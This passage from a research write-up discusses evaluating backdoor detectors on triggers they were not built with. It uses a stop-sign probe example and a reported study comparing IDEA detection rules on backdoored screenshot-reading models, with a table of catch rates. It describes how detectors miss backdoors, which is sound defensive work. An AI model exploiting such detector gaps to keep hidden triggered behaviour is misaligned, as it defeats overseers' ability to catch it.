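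Christiano and colleagues note that the argument covers only data poisoning, whereas their own game lets the attacker change the model in any way.

### Triggers the detector has not seen

Many experiments test a detector on the same trigger used to build it, which makes the result partly circular. If researchers train a linear probe on stop signs with and without a yellow square, it may learn to recognise yellow squares. High accuracy on new photographs with the same square shows that the probe can detect that trigger, but not that it would detect a different one, such as a flower sticker, or that it has found anything common to backdoors.

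A fairer test trains the probe on some triggers and tests it on others, preferably of a different kind. A sticker, a faint pattern across the whole image and a change of colour make a varied set, whereas four stickers in different colours are hardly more informative than one. The researchers should also choose the layer, threshold and settings without using the test trigger. Testing on new triggers also matters in practice, because Abad and colleagues found in March 2026 that a backdoor can remain after its known trigger is removed.

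Kou and colleagues show that results on familiar triggers can mislead. They compared several ways of combining IDEA's two measurements, leaving out each of the five backdoors in turn. A rule that used only the effect of blurring part of the screen was among the best on four backdoors but caught 43.5% of triggered steps on the fifth. Another rule, which added the two measurements together, caught 48.5% on the backdoor left out. The rule they chose raises an alarm if either measurement is unusual, and it caught at least 89% on every backdoor.

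However, they had chosen that rule after seeing results for all five backdoors, so they tested it unchanged on two new models. One was the same kind of model with a new trigger, a faint pattern of noise across the screen. The other was a different model, with 7 billion parameters and a familiar kind of trigger. For triggered steps on which the backdoor worked, the table shows the share that each method caught.

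| Method | New trigger | New model |
|---|---|---|
| IDEA, final rule | 97.5% | 88.3% |
| IDEA, earlier rule | 22.8% | 94.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.8% | 30.1% |
| Effect of blurring alone | 98.5% | 11.6% |

The final rule was the only one that did well in both tests, though it was the best in neither. Testing only on the new trigger would have favored the simple distance, which missed about 70% of triggered steps on the new model.

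The first attempt at the new-trigger test failed because the researchers forgot to resize the screenshots as they had in training, so the trigger never activated the backdoor. If they hadn't checked the model's actions, they might have blamed the detector for missing a backdoor that wasn't active.
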